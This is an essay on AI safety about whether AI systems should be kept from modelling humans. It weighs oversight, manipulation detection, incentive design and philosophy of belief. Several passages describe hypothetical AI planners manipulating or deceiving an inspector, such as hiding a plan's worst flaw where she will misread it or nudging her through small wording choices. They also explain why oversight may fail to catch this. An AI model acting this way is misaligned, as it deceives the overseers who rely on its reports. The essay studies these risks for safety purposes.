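The 2019 essay explained why human models are dangerous, but by the time of that conversation, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding them was that overseers could enforce a complete ban. Overseers who can inspect an AI's internal activity only roughly might still be able to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people. If all thinking about people is forbidden, that distinction is enough to rule out manipulation. If some is allowed, they have to distinguish harmless modelling of people from manipulation, which Garrabrant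 considered much harder. He guessed that twenty years of serious work might make it possible to recognise thoughts about people, but saw no hope of telling a very capable AI that was trying to manipulate its overseers from one that was legitimately learning from them.

Suppose the planner predicts that the inspector will misread a chart of braking distances. It could make the chart clearer, or put the plan's worst flaw in the part she will misread. Both uses rely on the same prediction, so an overseer who finds it inside the AI learns almost nothing about what the AI intends. But if the system should contain no information about inspectors, finding the prediction would be reason enough to shut the system down.

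This argument supports restricting the subject matter more than it supports listing permitted models. Once the planner is allowed to model passengers, overseers who find information about people inside it still have to work out whether that information belongs to a permitted model. That may be feasible for a queue formula with three numbers, but it gets harder with each richer model the designers add.

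Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in an AI that models people, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He also argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on the source of its feedback. People could train a system to do physics by showing it how they break problems into parts, and it might still learn little about them. Garrabrant partly agreed. He thought the best version of this method should work almost as well on physics if well-intentioned aliens replaced the human teachers. On this view, a ban on human feedback is the wrong restriction, and designers should choose tasks like physics over tasks like marketing.

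Shah changed his mind about one kind of feedback: comments on an AI's reasoning, which reveal more about its trainers than a score does. He guessed that such comments might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made up that number. In a system for sales or marketing, they might add only 1%, because that work already requires so much knowledge of people.

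Giving up those comments has its own risk, because an AI that gets feedback only on its answers may reach them by methods that nobody understands or would approve of. Garrabrant accepted this, but said the two risks differ in kind and researchers should work on both, because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan. Shah thought a plan using human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

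Shah's strongest objection was that a science system could become more dangerous as it grew more capable. He thought a somewhat superhuman one might well be safer than an AI that learned from people, because an AI needs to understand people to betray them successfully. A far more capable one frightened him more, because if it had goals, it would probably want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly and turn on them. An AI that learned from human feedback would know about people from the start, but its trainers would at least have had a chance to make it want to help them. Ignorance of people may therefore protect the operator only while the AI has no reason or no means to learn about them. Garrabrant replied to Shah that he didn't want to rely on science systems forever.

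### The cost of doing without human models

Some very capable systems need no model of people. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. In both cases, anyone can check the answer without asking what people want. Shah doubted that builders could get good general scientific reasoning this way, because learning to reason from people seemed much easier than discovering how to from scratch. Since then, the systems that have become good at many sciences have mostly been language models trained on human writing, as his view would suggest.

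Go may also be a misleading example because it is competitive. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI assumes that its opponent will play perfectly and chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI assumes that its partner will play perfectly and chooses a move that would then earn 8 points. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1. An AI that overestimates people can therefore still beat them, but it may do badly when it has to cooperate with them.

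They tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many onion soups as they can. Some AI cooks had trained only with other AI cooks, and others with a small neural network that imitated recordings of human players. Sixty people each played with one type of cook in five kitchens. The cooks that had trained with the imitator scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. In one kitchen, the cooks trained without human data usually went round the counter in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

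The imitator was a crude model of people that chose the next move directly from a description of the kitchen, with no variable for what the player believed or wanted. Carroll and colleagues found that it predicted real players much less well than simulated ones, yet training with it still helped. Designers could reasonably include such a model in a list of permitted models, so this result suggests that even a short list might keep much of the benefit that a complete ban would lose.

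Later researchers found that AI cooks could do well without any human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 AI cooks separately and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new cook to work with all the copies, which differed in their habits and varied widely in skill. In games with 114 people, the new cook outscored cooks trained with an AI that imitated people, and the players preferred it. When the new cook trained only with fully skilled copies, its average with a simulated human fell from 10.6 dishes per game to 4.7. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise found, in games with 40 people, that practice with varied and imperfect partners helps an AI work with humans.

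Practising with varied partners doesn't teach an AI what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. A cook trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, which made the soups worthless. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method assumes a known, fixed goal and may produce poor partners if people approach the task differently. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) generated a wider range of practice partners from either human recordings or simulated players, and both versions got better results with real people.

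*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) has the result most relevant to training in generated worlds. Its AI cook practised only with itself, but in a huge variety of program-generated kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment in 2019. Eighty people then played with AI cooks in two kitchens that this cook had never seen. It outscored a cook trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, which had practised in those two kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, the best existing method, but people found it less frustrating and bumped into it less often. Jha and colleagues think it had learned general norms, such as keeping out of other cooks' way.

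These studies show that an AI can work with people without data about people, but not that it can do so without modelling them. E3T uses no human data but includes a network that predicts what its partner will do next. The cook that Strouse and colleagues trained had to adjust to whoever it worked with. Such skills apply to partners in general, so an AI that learned them in an artificial world could use them with the first inspector it met. Training it in worlds with no other agents would prevent this, but would also give it no practice at keeping out of anyone's way.

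The game may also be a poor test of how well an AI works with new partners. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that cooks often fail because an unfamiliar partner leads them into situations they never encountered in training. If so, part of the apparent benefit of a human model in 2019 may have come from training in a wider range of situations.

How much usefulness the ban sacrifices therefore depends heavily on the task. In a comment under the proposal on Arbital, Paul Christiano said he could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but thought this "sufficiently improbable" that it wasn't worth considering until researchers ran out of urgent things to think about. He thought people would accept such a loss of usefulness only if a very well-coordinated group took over the world or the world itself became very well coordinated, and if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had also failed.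 He is probably right about general assistants, which people value largely because they understand what their users want. But the makers of a protein-folding program lose nothing by leaving people out of it. The tram operator is in between, since it could get a usable network from trip tables and queue formulas, as long as its own engineers work out what passengers want.

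## Treating mind-modelling as a matter of degree and restricting its use

The bans on belief attribution, agent-like structure and accurate prediction, and the list of permitted models, all depend on designers being able to separate modelling a mind from modelling the rest of the world. In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah doubted that whether an AI models humans is a yes-or-no question, and proposed rating AI systems from 0 to 10 by how much they do so. He said that every task gives an AI some incentive to model people, in a broad sense. He also suspected that nobody can draw a sharp line between good reasoning and what humans want, which was one of his reasons for improving safety bit by bit instead of looking for a single clean distinction.

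On this scale, a queue formula might score 1, a planner that models how inspectors in general respond to long annexes might score 5, and one that has modelled this particular inspector for months might score 9. But Shah didn't say what a point measures, so one engineer could reasonably give a planner a 3 and another could give it a 7.

### Believers and thermostats

The philosophical case for a scale comes mostly from Dennett's account of belief. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when an engineer works out how far a tram will slide on wet rails. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail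 if the clock is damaged. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act accordingly.

Dennett's rule is to assume that people believe the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will mostly cite true beliefs. For example, the passenger at the old tram stop wrongly thinks his tram leaves from there because he correctly remembers that it did yesterday.

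Dennett then makes the stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He considers the objection that this would include the lectern he is speaking from. Someone could correctly predict that the lectern won't move by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put, so the stance adds no predictive power.

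One can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so its "belief" is hardly about rooms. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device less able to work when connected to anything else, and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of this room. He finds "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat turns into a system that really represents the world.

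This affects a ban on modelling minds. If Dennett is right, the passenger's belief about the stop is a pattern in what he does and would do: he walks east, waits, ignores the arrow, and turns round when someone tells him about the move. A system that captures this pattern has to some degree modelled the belief, whether engineers call the relevant part a belief variable or a column of ticket records. A record of where he last caught a tram captures a little of the pattern, and a planner that also takes account of notices, maps and text messages captures more. On this view, the logical problem in animal psychology is much less serious, because a rule that predicts the same behaviour as the belief would, across a wide enough range, is a model of that belief.

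### The Martians and the stockbroker

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this makes belief depend on who is looking. Suppose Martians arrive who are so good at physics that they can predict people particle by particle. They can predict the closing value of the Dow Jones share index days ahead without treating anyone as having beliefs. To them we are like thermostats to clever engineers, so perhaps from their point of view we aren't believers.

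Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real, objective pattern, even though all their predictions are correct. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But they miss the pattern if they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by other brokers, would have placed the same order and had almost the same effect on the market.

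He also imagines a contest in which a human and the Martian predict what will happen after a phone call. The caller tells a woman that he or she will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and the woman asks the caller to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating, among many other things, how the car will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to anyone who lacks the intentional stance.

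An AI that worked like the Martians could predict the inspector's every signature and still, by Dennett's standard, miss her beliefs, so it would score close to 0 on a scale of mind-modelling. But it would carry about the highest possible risk of mind crime, because predicting her particle by particle presumably means running a complete simulation of her brain. A single scale therefore can't measure both how well a system understands minds and how likely it is to create one.

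No real computer could work like this. As Dennett points out in *Real Patterns* (1991), you can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but you have no hope of predicting it by tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles. Any practical system has to take shortcuts, and beliefs and desires are the best shortcut anyone has found for predicting people in unfamiliar situations.

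### What makes a pattern real

Dennett uses a test from information theory for whether a pattern is real: data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a list of every item. He prints a frame of 900 black and white dots in which ten black dots always follow ten white ones. Listing the dots takes 900 bits, while stating the rule takes far fewer. If the printer gets a random quarter of the dots wrong, an exact description needs the rule and a set of corrections. The corrections take about 900 × (−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75), or 730 bits, so the description is still shorter than the list. If the printer gets half of them wrong, the corrections alone take 900 bits, and no usable pattern is left.

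This suggests a unit for Shah's scale, the number of bits that a system's model of people saves in predicting what they do. But this is close to the measure of information behind person-specific accuracy and has the same weakness, because it depends on what the testers count as background knowledge.

A pattern can also be real without being visible in any of the parts. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, one with exactly two stays as it is, and any other turns off. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. An observer could predict its next move by repeatedly applying the rule to trillions of cells, or by working out its best move. No single cell represents a wish to win. Engineers who search an AI's internals for a model of the inspector could face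 the same difficulty, because the model may be apparent only to someone who already suspects what the whole network is doing.

Sometimes there may be no fact about which beliefs a system has modelled. Dennett describes two observers who predict a woman called Ella's behaviour from different accounts of what she believes and wants. Both do well over the years but fail on different occasions, and he argues that there need be no deeper fact that settles which account is right. Two auditors could similarly disagree about the tram planner. One says that it represents the inspector as trusting long annexes, the other that it represents her as wanting to go home, and both descriptions fit nearly all its forecasts. There might then be no definite answer to whether the planner violates a ban on attributing particular beliefs, although the auditors could still agree on how well it predicts her.

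### The realist reply

Many philosophers think that a belief is more than a pattern in behaviour. On one such view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content. Its advocates include Dretske and Jerry Fodor. Fodor thought that these representations are sentences in an internal language.

If they are right, there is again a boundary between modelling the environment and modelling a mind. A doctor who predicts the course of a fever from charts of earlier fevers hasn't modelled the virus, however good the charts are. Likewise, an AI that predicts the inspector's behaviour from cues would have modelled that behaviour but not her beliefs, unless something in the AI represented the states in her head that produce it.

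Dennett's position can also look unstable. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of a view he saw other philosophers converging on: strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, but in practice we can't do without talking about them. By 1991 he was calling his own view a mild realism and comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by taking an object apart, but the concept is useful enough to take seriously.

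He allows that Fodor may be right about the brain. Adding 10% to what a system has to handle tends to make its design many times more complicated, so the brain must have some compact way of representing things, and language is the only good model of one that we have. But while he considers it beyond doubt that belief talk picks out a real pattern in behaviour, he treats it as a hypothesis that a matching set of structures in the brain produces that pattern, so someone can doubt the hypothesis and still accept the pattern.

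The realist's boundary is in the wrong place for designers who fear manipulation, because an AI can manipulate the inspector without representing her beliefs. The realist reply is more useful against mind crime, where the harm depends on what happens inside the computation, but even there a representation of someone's beliefs may be nothing like a being that can suffer.

### A limit without a boundary

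A ban doesn't need a natural boundary. Speed limits prevent deaths even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at exactly 50 kilometres an hour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which applies Dennett's ideas to AI safety, takes a similar approach to agency. It suggests that people ask how far it makes sense to regard a system as an agent, given what they know about it, rather than debate whether it is one.

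But the number of bits of information about a person isn't closely tied to harm the way speed is, since the planner's ticket records can supply more bits than the inspector's more dangerous file. A limit above zero also gives up the advantage Garrabrant saw in a complete ban, which is that overseers could treat every thought about people as a violation.

An AI's designers could allow a prediction for one purpose and forbid it for another. Speed limits are similarly lower outside schools than on motorways, because the same speed does more harm near a school.

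### Predicting opinions without trying to change them

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give a mathematical version of this idea in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They distinguish an incentive to observe something from an incentive to control it. Their diagrams show causes as arrows and mark the agent's decisions and goals, so engineers can see from the arrows where either incentive could arise.

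Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use such diagrams in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* to remove one incentive while leaving the other. They focus on what they call "delicate" parts of the world, where goals are hard to write and deliberate interference easily does harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since even a designer who could reward an AI for giving people the right politics probably shouldn't.

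Suppose the tram operator rewards its AI for passenger numbers. The AI can raise them in two ways:

action → better service → more passengers

action → changed opinions → more passengers

The operator is happy for the AI to use the first path but not the second. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove the arrow from the action to opinions when they calculate the reward. They score each action as if opinions had stayed as they would have been under some default action:

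score(a) = reward from a, with opinions as they would be under the default

For example, the number of daily passengers might be 50,000 times the share of residents who favour trams, plus 2,000 if the AI adds rush-hour services. At present 40% favour trams, so there are 20,000 passengers if the AI does nothing. Extra services raise this to 22,000. A campaign of frightening messages about car accidents raises support to 60% and passengers to 30,000. An AI that maximises passengers chooses the campaign. The path-specific objective is calculated with support held at 40%, so the campaign scores only 20,000 and the AI adds the services instead.

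The AI can still predict opinions and act on its predictions. If a new fuel tax is about to raise support to 60%, the AI can prepare for 30,000 passengers, because that change would also happen under the default. However, it gets no credit for the goodwill that reliable trams create, because that also affects passenger numbers through opinions.

One of the experiments shows that the restriction doesn't stop an agent from exploiting an accident. The agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short way runs beside a river, and a person is blocking it. Taking the long way earns 1 point and the short way 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent scored as if the person stays on the path takes the long way. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short way, and when the researchers made a tenth of its actions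 random, its average reward rose to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues often want an agent to adapt like this, but it is less welcome with a human inspector, because an AI with no incentive to confuse her might still exploit confusion she already has.

They also list reasons for treating something as delicate, and one is that somebody else uses it to measure the AI's performance. The inspector's opinion of the tram plan fits this description. But if the AI gets no credit for changing her opinion, it can't be working towards her approval, and the engineers have to give it another target, such as short journeys in a simulated city. Her signature would then serve only as a check on the plan, and the AI would have no reason to take account of anything she notices that the simulation leaves out.

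A system can still influence users after its incentive to do so is removed. In a simulated news service, users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific scoring slowed this change in their tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But their tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. They worry, for example, that the articles a user finds most interesting may also happen to be the ones that radicalise them.

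The score is also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, designers can't use experiments alone to measure how much of an effect travels along each path, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions. The most principled version requires them to work out how people's opinions would have developed under the default policy, and opinions are hard to observe. The restriction therefore works best when somebody has a good model of the people it protects, but the other bans would forbid such a model. Holding opinions at today's values avoids this problem, but only makes sense if they wouldn't have changed much anyway.

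### Hiding information about people

In 2021 Christiano considered a different way to stop an AI from misusing a model of humans, which was to hide facts about humans and the training process from it. Suppose an operator trains an AI to answer questions such as "Is this bridge strong enough?", and people mark the answers. The AI could learn to report what it knows about the bridge, or to predict what a human marker would say. Both policies earn full marks whenever the markers are right, but only the first would reveal a crack that every human would miss. Christiano feared that predicting the marker might be easier to learn. Hiding those facts would make the markers harder to predict, so the AI might answer honestly instead.

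He concluded that this probably isn't a good approach. Some information about people always gets through, if only from the things they have made. The AI also learns how humans see the world from the marked answers, and secrecy elsewhere can't prevent that. He compared the plan to security through obscurity, because its safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that gets steadily better at working things out. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI had a good model of both humans and its own training.

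Designers might test for leaks by training a second system to extract facts about humans from the first one's internal activity, while training the first to prevent this. The discussion of Christiano's idea identifies a flaw in such tests. The second system must not already contain those facts, or its success wouldn't show that they came from the first. But if designers limit what the second system can learn, the first may be able to hide information from it.

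### Intent that models recognise but ignore

A restriction on use makes sense only if a system can represent something about a person without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, July 2026) found that language models sometimes do this without anyone restricting them. The study gave models messages from people showing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some wanted recognition and others wanted criticism. The messages ended the same way, and only an earlier sentence showed which the person wanted.

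Kwon used 120 messages, covering 60 objects and eight wordings of each wish. Kwon trained a probe on seven of the wordings and tested it on the eighth, using the model's internal activity just before it replied. The probe was right every time in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. Kwon then tested whether the models held back unrequested feedback when the wish was for recognition, and whether they did so more often after "steering". Steering means adding a direction associated with that wish to the model's internal activity.

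| Model | Probe accuracy | Respected the wish by default | Respected it after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 93% | 96% |

A test that checked only whether a representation was present would give the same result for all six models, although three of them often didn't use what they had represented. Three human raters, who didn't know which replies came from steered models, agreed well on which replies offered feedback, and their majority verdict matched the automatic measure 88% of the time.

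The probe could also detect the wish when people only implied it, for example by saying that the object was a present for their mother or was going into their portfolio. In these cases it was right 87% to 95% of the time, though word counts alone reached 65%.

In two of the Qwen models, the steering setting that stopped unwanted feedback also stopped most of the feedback that people had explicitly requested, which fell from 77% to 7% of replies in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other. An operator who used steering to control how the planner uses its knowledge of inspectors might also lose some uses of that knowledge that it wants to keep.

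The models are small by current standards, and Kwon wrote the messages, so the percentages may not carry over to larger systems or real conversations. The study also measured only one kind of behaviour, and a model that offered unwanted feedback may still have responded to the wish by using a warmer tone. The results are good evidence that a model can represent an intention and still fail to act accordingly, but much weaker evidence that it leaves the intention entirely unused.

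### Observing what a prediction is for

The main objection to restricting use is that the use of information is harder to observe than its presence. In another set of messages in Kwon's study, people described a difficulty and wanted either sympathy or a solution. The probe identified which they wanted with 71% to 86% accuracy, but steering along the direction it had found changed the replies no more than steering along random directions did. The experiment therefore showed that the information was present, but couldn't show whether it influenced anything.

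Unlike Kwon, someone checking the tram planner may not know which behaviour to look for. If the planner puts a picture of the wheelchair ramps on the first page, it may have predicted that the inspector cares about ramps, or it may have put an important feature first. Replacing her file with another inspector's could show that the planner uses information about her, but not whether it uses it to answer her concerns or to distract her from the braking distances.

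Small uses are harder still to catch. Suppose a plan contains 200 choices of wording, and the planner makes each one to raise the inspector's chance of signing by 0.1 percentage points. If the effects add up, they raise her chance by 20 points. To detect any one of them reliably, testers would need nearly four million verdicts on each version of the wording. They could detect the combined effect with about a hundred verdicts each on the planner's version and a plainly worded one, but an honest plan that was easier to understand might produce the same difference.

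## Borderline cases, and how European law rules on some of them

Six cases show that belief attribution, agent-like structure and person-specific accuracy can occur separately. This makes a ban on modelling minds harder to write, because designers cannot simply test for whichever of the three is easiest to detect.

| System | Attributes beliefs or desires? | Contains an agent-like part? | Predicts a particular person unusually well? |
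|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers modelled as a fluid | No | No | No |
| A choice model that gives travellers utilities | Desires, arguably | Depends on the test | No |
| A lookup table of one man's behaviour | No | No | Yes |
| A chess engine's imagined opponent | No | Yes | No |
| An assistant that misjudges what people believe | Yes | No | No |
| A particle-by-particle simulation of a brain | Not as a separate representation | Yes | Yes |

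The easy case is a model that treats a crowd as a fluid, which engineers can use to work out how fast people clear a tram station. If a corridor 4 metres wide holds 1.5 people per square metre and they move at 1 metre per second, 6 people pass any point each second. The crowd flows towards the exit because the engineers entered that direction. The real passengers want to go home, but nothing in the model represents that wish or acts on it, and the model treats all passengers alike.

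### A choice model and a new railway

Around 1970, most city transport planners used a model borrowed from physics. The economist Daniel McFadden (2002) explains in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that they divided a city into zones and assumed that the number of trips between two zones was proportional to the zones' sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time. They called this the "gravity model", after the equation for the attraction between two bodies. Like the fluid model, it doesn't represent what anyone wants. But it is little use for predicting what people will do when a city reroutes a bus or opens a railway, and it discards details such as whether a traveller has a car available.

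McFadden modelled individual travellers instead. Each option i gets a score V_i, called its utility, and the probability that a traveller picks it is

P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the general form of the logit formula on the tram planner's list of permitted models. To derive it, suppose that a traveller's full utility for an option is V_i plus a random term, which stands for everything the analyst can't observe, and that the traveller takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and all follow a particular lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities are exactly those in the formula.

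Suppose V falls by 0.05 for every minute of travel and by 0.2 for every euro. A city with cars and buses then opens a tram line.

| Option | Time | Cost | V | exp(V) | Share before the tram | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 min | €6 | −2.2 | 0.111 | 55% | 34% |
| Bus | 40 min | €2 | −2.4 | 0.091 | 45% | 28% |
| Tram | 30 min | €3 | −2.1 | 0.122 | – | 38% |

Nobody in this city has ever taken a tram, so there are no tram journeys to learn from. The formula can still give a forecast because it applies the weights for time and money to the new option.

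McFadden tested the method on BART, the electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. The official 1973 forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of all journeys to work. McFadden's team surveyed residents before the line opened and predicted 6.3%. When the team interviewed the same people again in 1975, the actual share was 6.2%.

McFadden says that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons" about BART. It had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. It had also predicted that buses would carry 14.9% of journeys, when they carried 12.2%, and that 55.8% of people would drive alone, when 59.9% did. For buses and BART together, the forecast was 21.2% and the actual share was 18.4%, so the near-perfect figure for BART was partly due to luck. The formula may have contributed to the error on buses, though McFadden doesn't give this as the reason. Under the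 formula, any new option takes the same fraction of each existing option's users (38% in the example), but a railway might be expected to attract a larger share of bus passengers than of drivers.

The official forecast relied only loosely on a gravity model and, by McFadden's account, included some boosterism, so the comparison was not a fair test of physics against psychology either.

Whether a ban on belief attribution covers this model depends on what the utilities are. They look like desires. In the example, dividing the weight on a minute by the weight on a euro gives €0.25 per minute, so travellers will pay €15 to save an hour, and it is natural to describe that as something they want. McFadden also derived the method from the economist's assumption that people with varied tastes pursue their own interests.

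On the other hand, analysts estimate the weights entirely from choices, and the weights may not describe anybody. If half the travellers would pay €25 to save an hour and the other half €5, a single figure of around €15 could fit the city's totals fairly well while being wrong for every traveller. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that McFadden also adapted his travel models to subjects far from transport, including the use of household appliances and the valuation of public goods. He thinks such forecasts are often roughly right because people learn rules that keep them from acting plainly against their own interests, and he doesn't claim that they consciously maximise anything.

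The utilities are probably better described as summaries of behaviour than as desires, though they have the structure that desires would have. A strict ban on representing what people want might still forbid them, and the tram planner would then lose its best tool for predicting how people will use a line that doesn't exist yet.

Beliefs enter the model when engineers replace real travel times with the times people believe. McFadden thinks there is convincing evidence that perceptions control people's choices. For example, drivers respond more to parking charges than to the falling value of their cars. Suppose everyone in the example wrongly thinks that the tram takes 45 minutes. Putting 45 into the formula instead of 30 cuts the tram's share from 38% to 22%. The model now represents a belief. But engineers can get the same 22% without representing a belief, by keeping the true time and subtracting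 0.75 from the tram's score. The two versions differ only when something corrects the mistake. If the operator advertises the true time, an engineer using the first version knows to change the 45 to 30, but nothing in the second version shows that the 0.75 should be removed.

The choice model is also borderline as an agent, since it passes some formal tests of agency but has no mechanism for planning. It has no person-specific accuracy, because it gives the same probabilities to everyone in the same situation. Engineers could change that by fitting the weights to a single traveller's record.

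### A table of everything one man would do

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could converse for an hour as sensibly as a person. Its programmers list every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies make sense. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and types the next sentence from it. After the questioner replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

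Nobody could build the machine, because if the questioner types 30 sentences and has 1,000 to choose from each time, the list needs 10⁹⁰ branches, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block only needs it to be possible in principle. He argues that the senses can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a finite time, so a table could cover all of a person's behaviour, not just conversation. He also suggests that the programmers could use a psychological or physiological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

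A table like this for one man would predict his actions extremely well, but nothing in it would represent his beliefs. It would have one row for when his tram stop has moved and he has seen the notice, and another for when he hasn't seen it, but each row contains only a situation and an action. The table also retrieves actions rather than choosing them in pursuit of a goal. Engineers who judged it by its output alone might well conclude that it contains an agent, so the "no" in that column applies only if they look inside.

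Block's argument remains controversial. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But the table would predict the man equally well whoever is right about its intelligence.

Small tables are practical. Suppose the tram planner classifies each past plan by three yes-or-no features: whether the safety annex is long, whether wheelchair ramps are on the first page, and whether the plan arrived on a Friday. This gives eight rows, and 400 of the inspector's past verdicts would average 50 per row. The planner can then write every plan to match the row with the highest rate of signatures.

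A table may also not show how the AI made it. If an AI filled in the man's table by simulating him in every situation, any suffering would have happened before the table was finished, and inspecting the table wouldn't reveal it.

In another of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. An AI could predict the inspector in a similar way, by sending every draft to her former deputy and repeating the answer. Its person-specific accuracy would be high, although it contained no model of her.

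### Imagined opponents, mistaken assistants and simulated brains

A traditional chess engine chooses a move by assuming that its opponent will make the best reply. Suppose move A leads to a position worth either 3 or −5 points to the engine, depending on the reply, and move B leads to one worth either 1 or 0. The engine assumes the opponent will choose −5 after A and 0 after B, so it plays B. Part of its calculation therefore selects actions in pursuit of a goal, which is to leave the engine as badly off as possible.

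The engine would assume the same replies from a father trying to lose to his daughter as from a player trying to win, so it would predict the father's moves very badly. Its model of the opponent has an agent-like structure, and one could say that it includes a wish to win, but it doesn't represent what any actual player wants.

Similar calculations are useful where there is no opponent. To make a tram network robust, the planner might assume an adversary who always closes the stretch of track whose closure would strand the most passengers. If the worst closure strands 9,000 people in one design and 4,000 in another, the planner prefers the second. A ban broad enough to cover the chess engine's opponent would probably cover this adversary too, although neither is a model of anybody.

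The mistaken assistant is the reverse case. When a passenger at the new stop asks whether the tram is late, the assistant records that he thinks trams still leave from the old stop, and explains at length how to get to the new one. It does this with everyone, and its guesses about what people believe are no better than chance. It still attributes beliefs to them. Its model of the passenger is only a label with no goals of its own.

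This verdict holds only if the errors are unrelated to the truth. Suppose half of all passengers have a certain false belief and the assistant is wrong about nine in ten people. Anyone could reverse its guesses and be right about nine in ten, so the guesses would carry 0.53 bits, the same as if the assistant had been right about nine in ten. A test that only counted correct answers would not measure this information.

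A particle-by-particle simulation of a man's brain would contain an agent, because the simulated man would plan journeys and change his mind. If the simulation started from an accurate scan, it would also predict the real man's behaviour very well.

Whether the simulation attributes beliefs is harder to decide. The simulated man may have beliefs, but the system running him doesn't represent them as beliefs, any more than Dennett's Martians represent a stockbroker's. That changes if the AI asks the simulated man where he thinks the tram leaves from and stores the answer, because it then has a record of his belief that it can use elsewhere.

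The lookup table, the imagined opponent and the mistaken assistant each meet only one of the three definitions, so a system that passes a test for one kind of mind-modelling may not pass the others. The two definitions that depend on a system's internal structure don't cover the lookup table, which is the case most useful for manipulating the inspector. A limit on accuracy would cover the table, but it would also allow a simulated passenger who suffers, as long as he didn't resemble any particular person.

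### What an employer may infer from a face

European lawmakers have already had to draw such a line. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans some systems that infer what is going on in people's minds, and the bans have applied since February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

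The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of the body or its movements, such as facial images, voices, gait and typing rhythm. The Act bans selling or using AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as also covering intentions.

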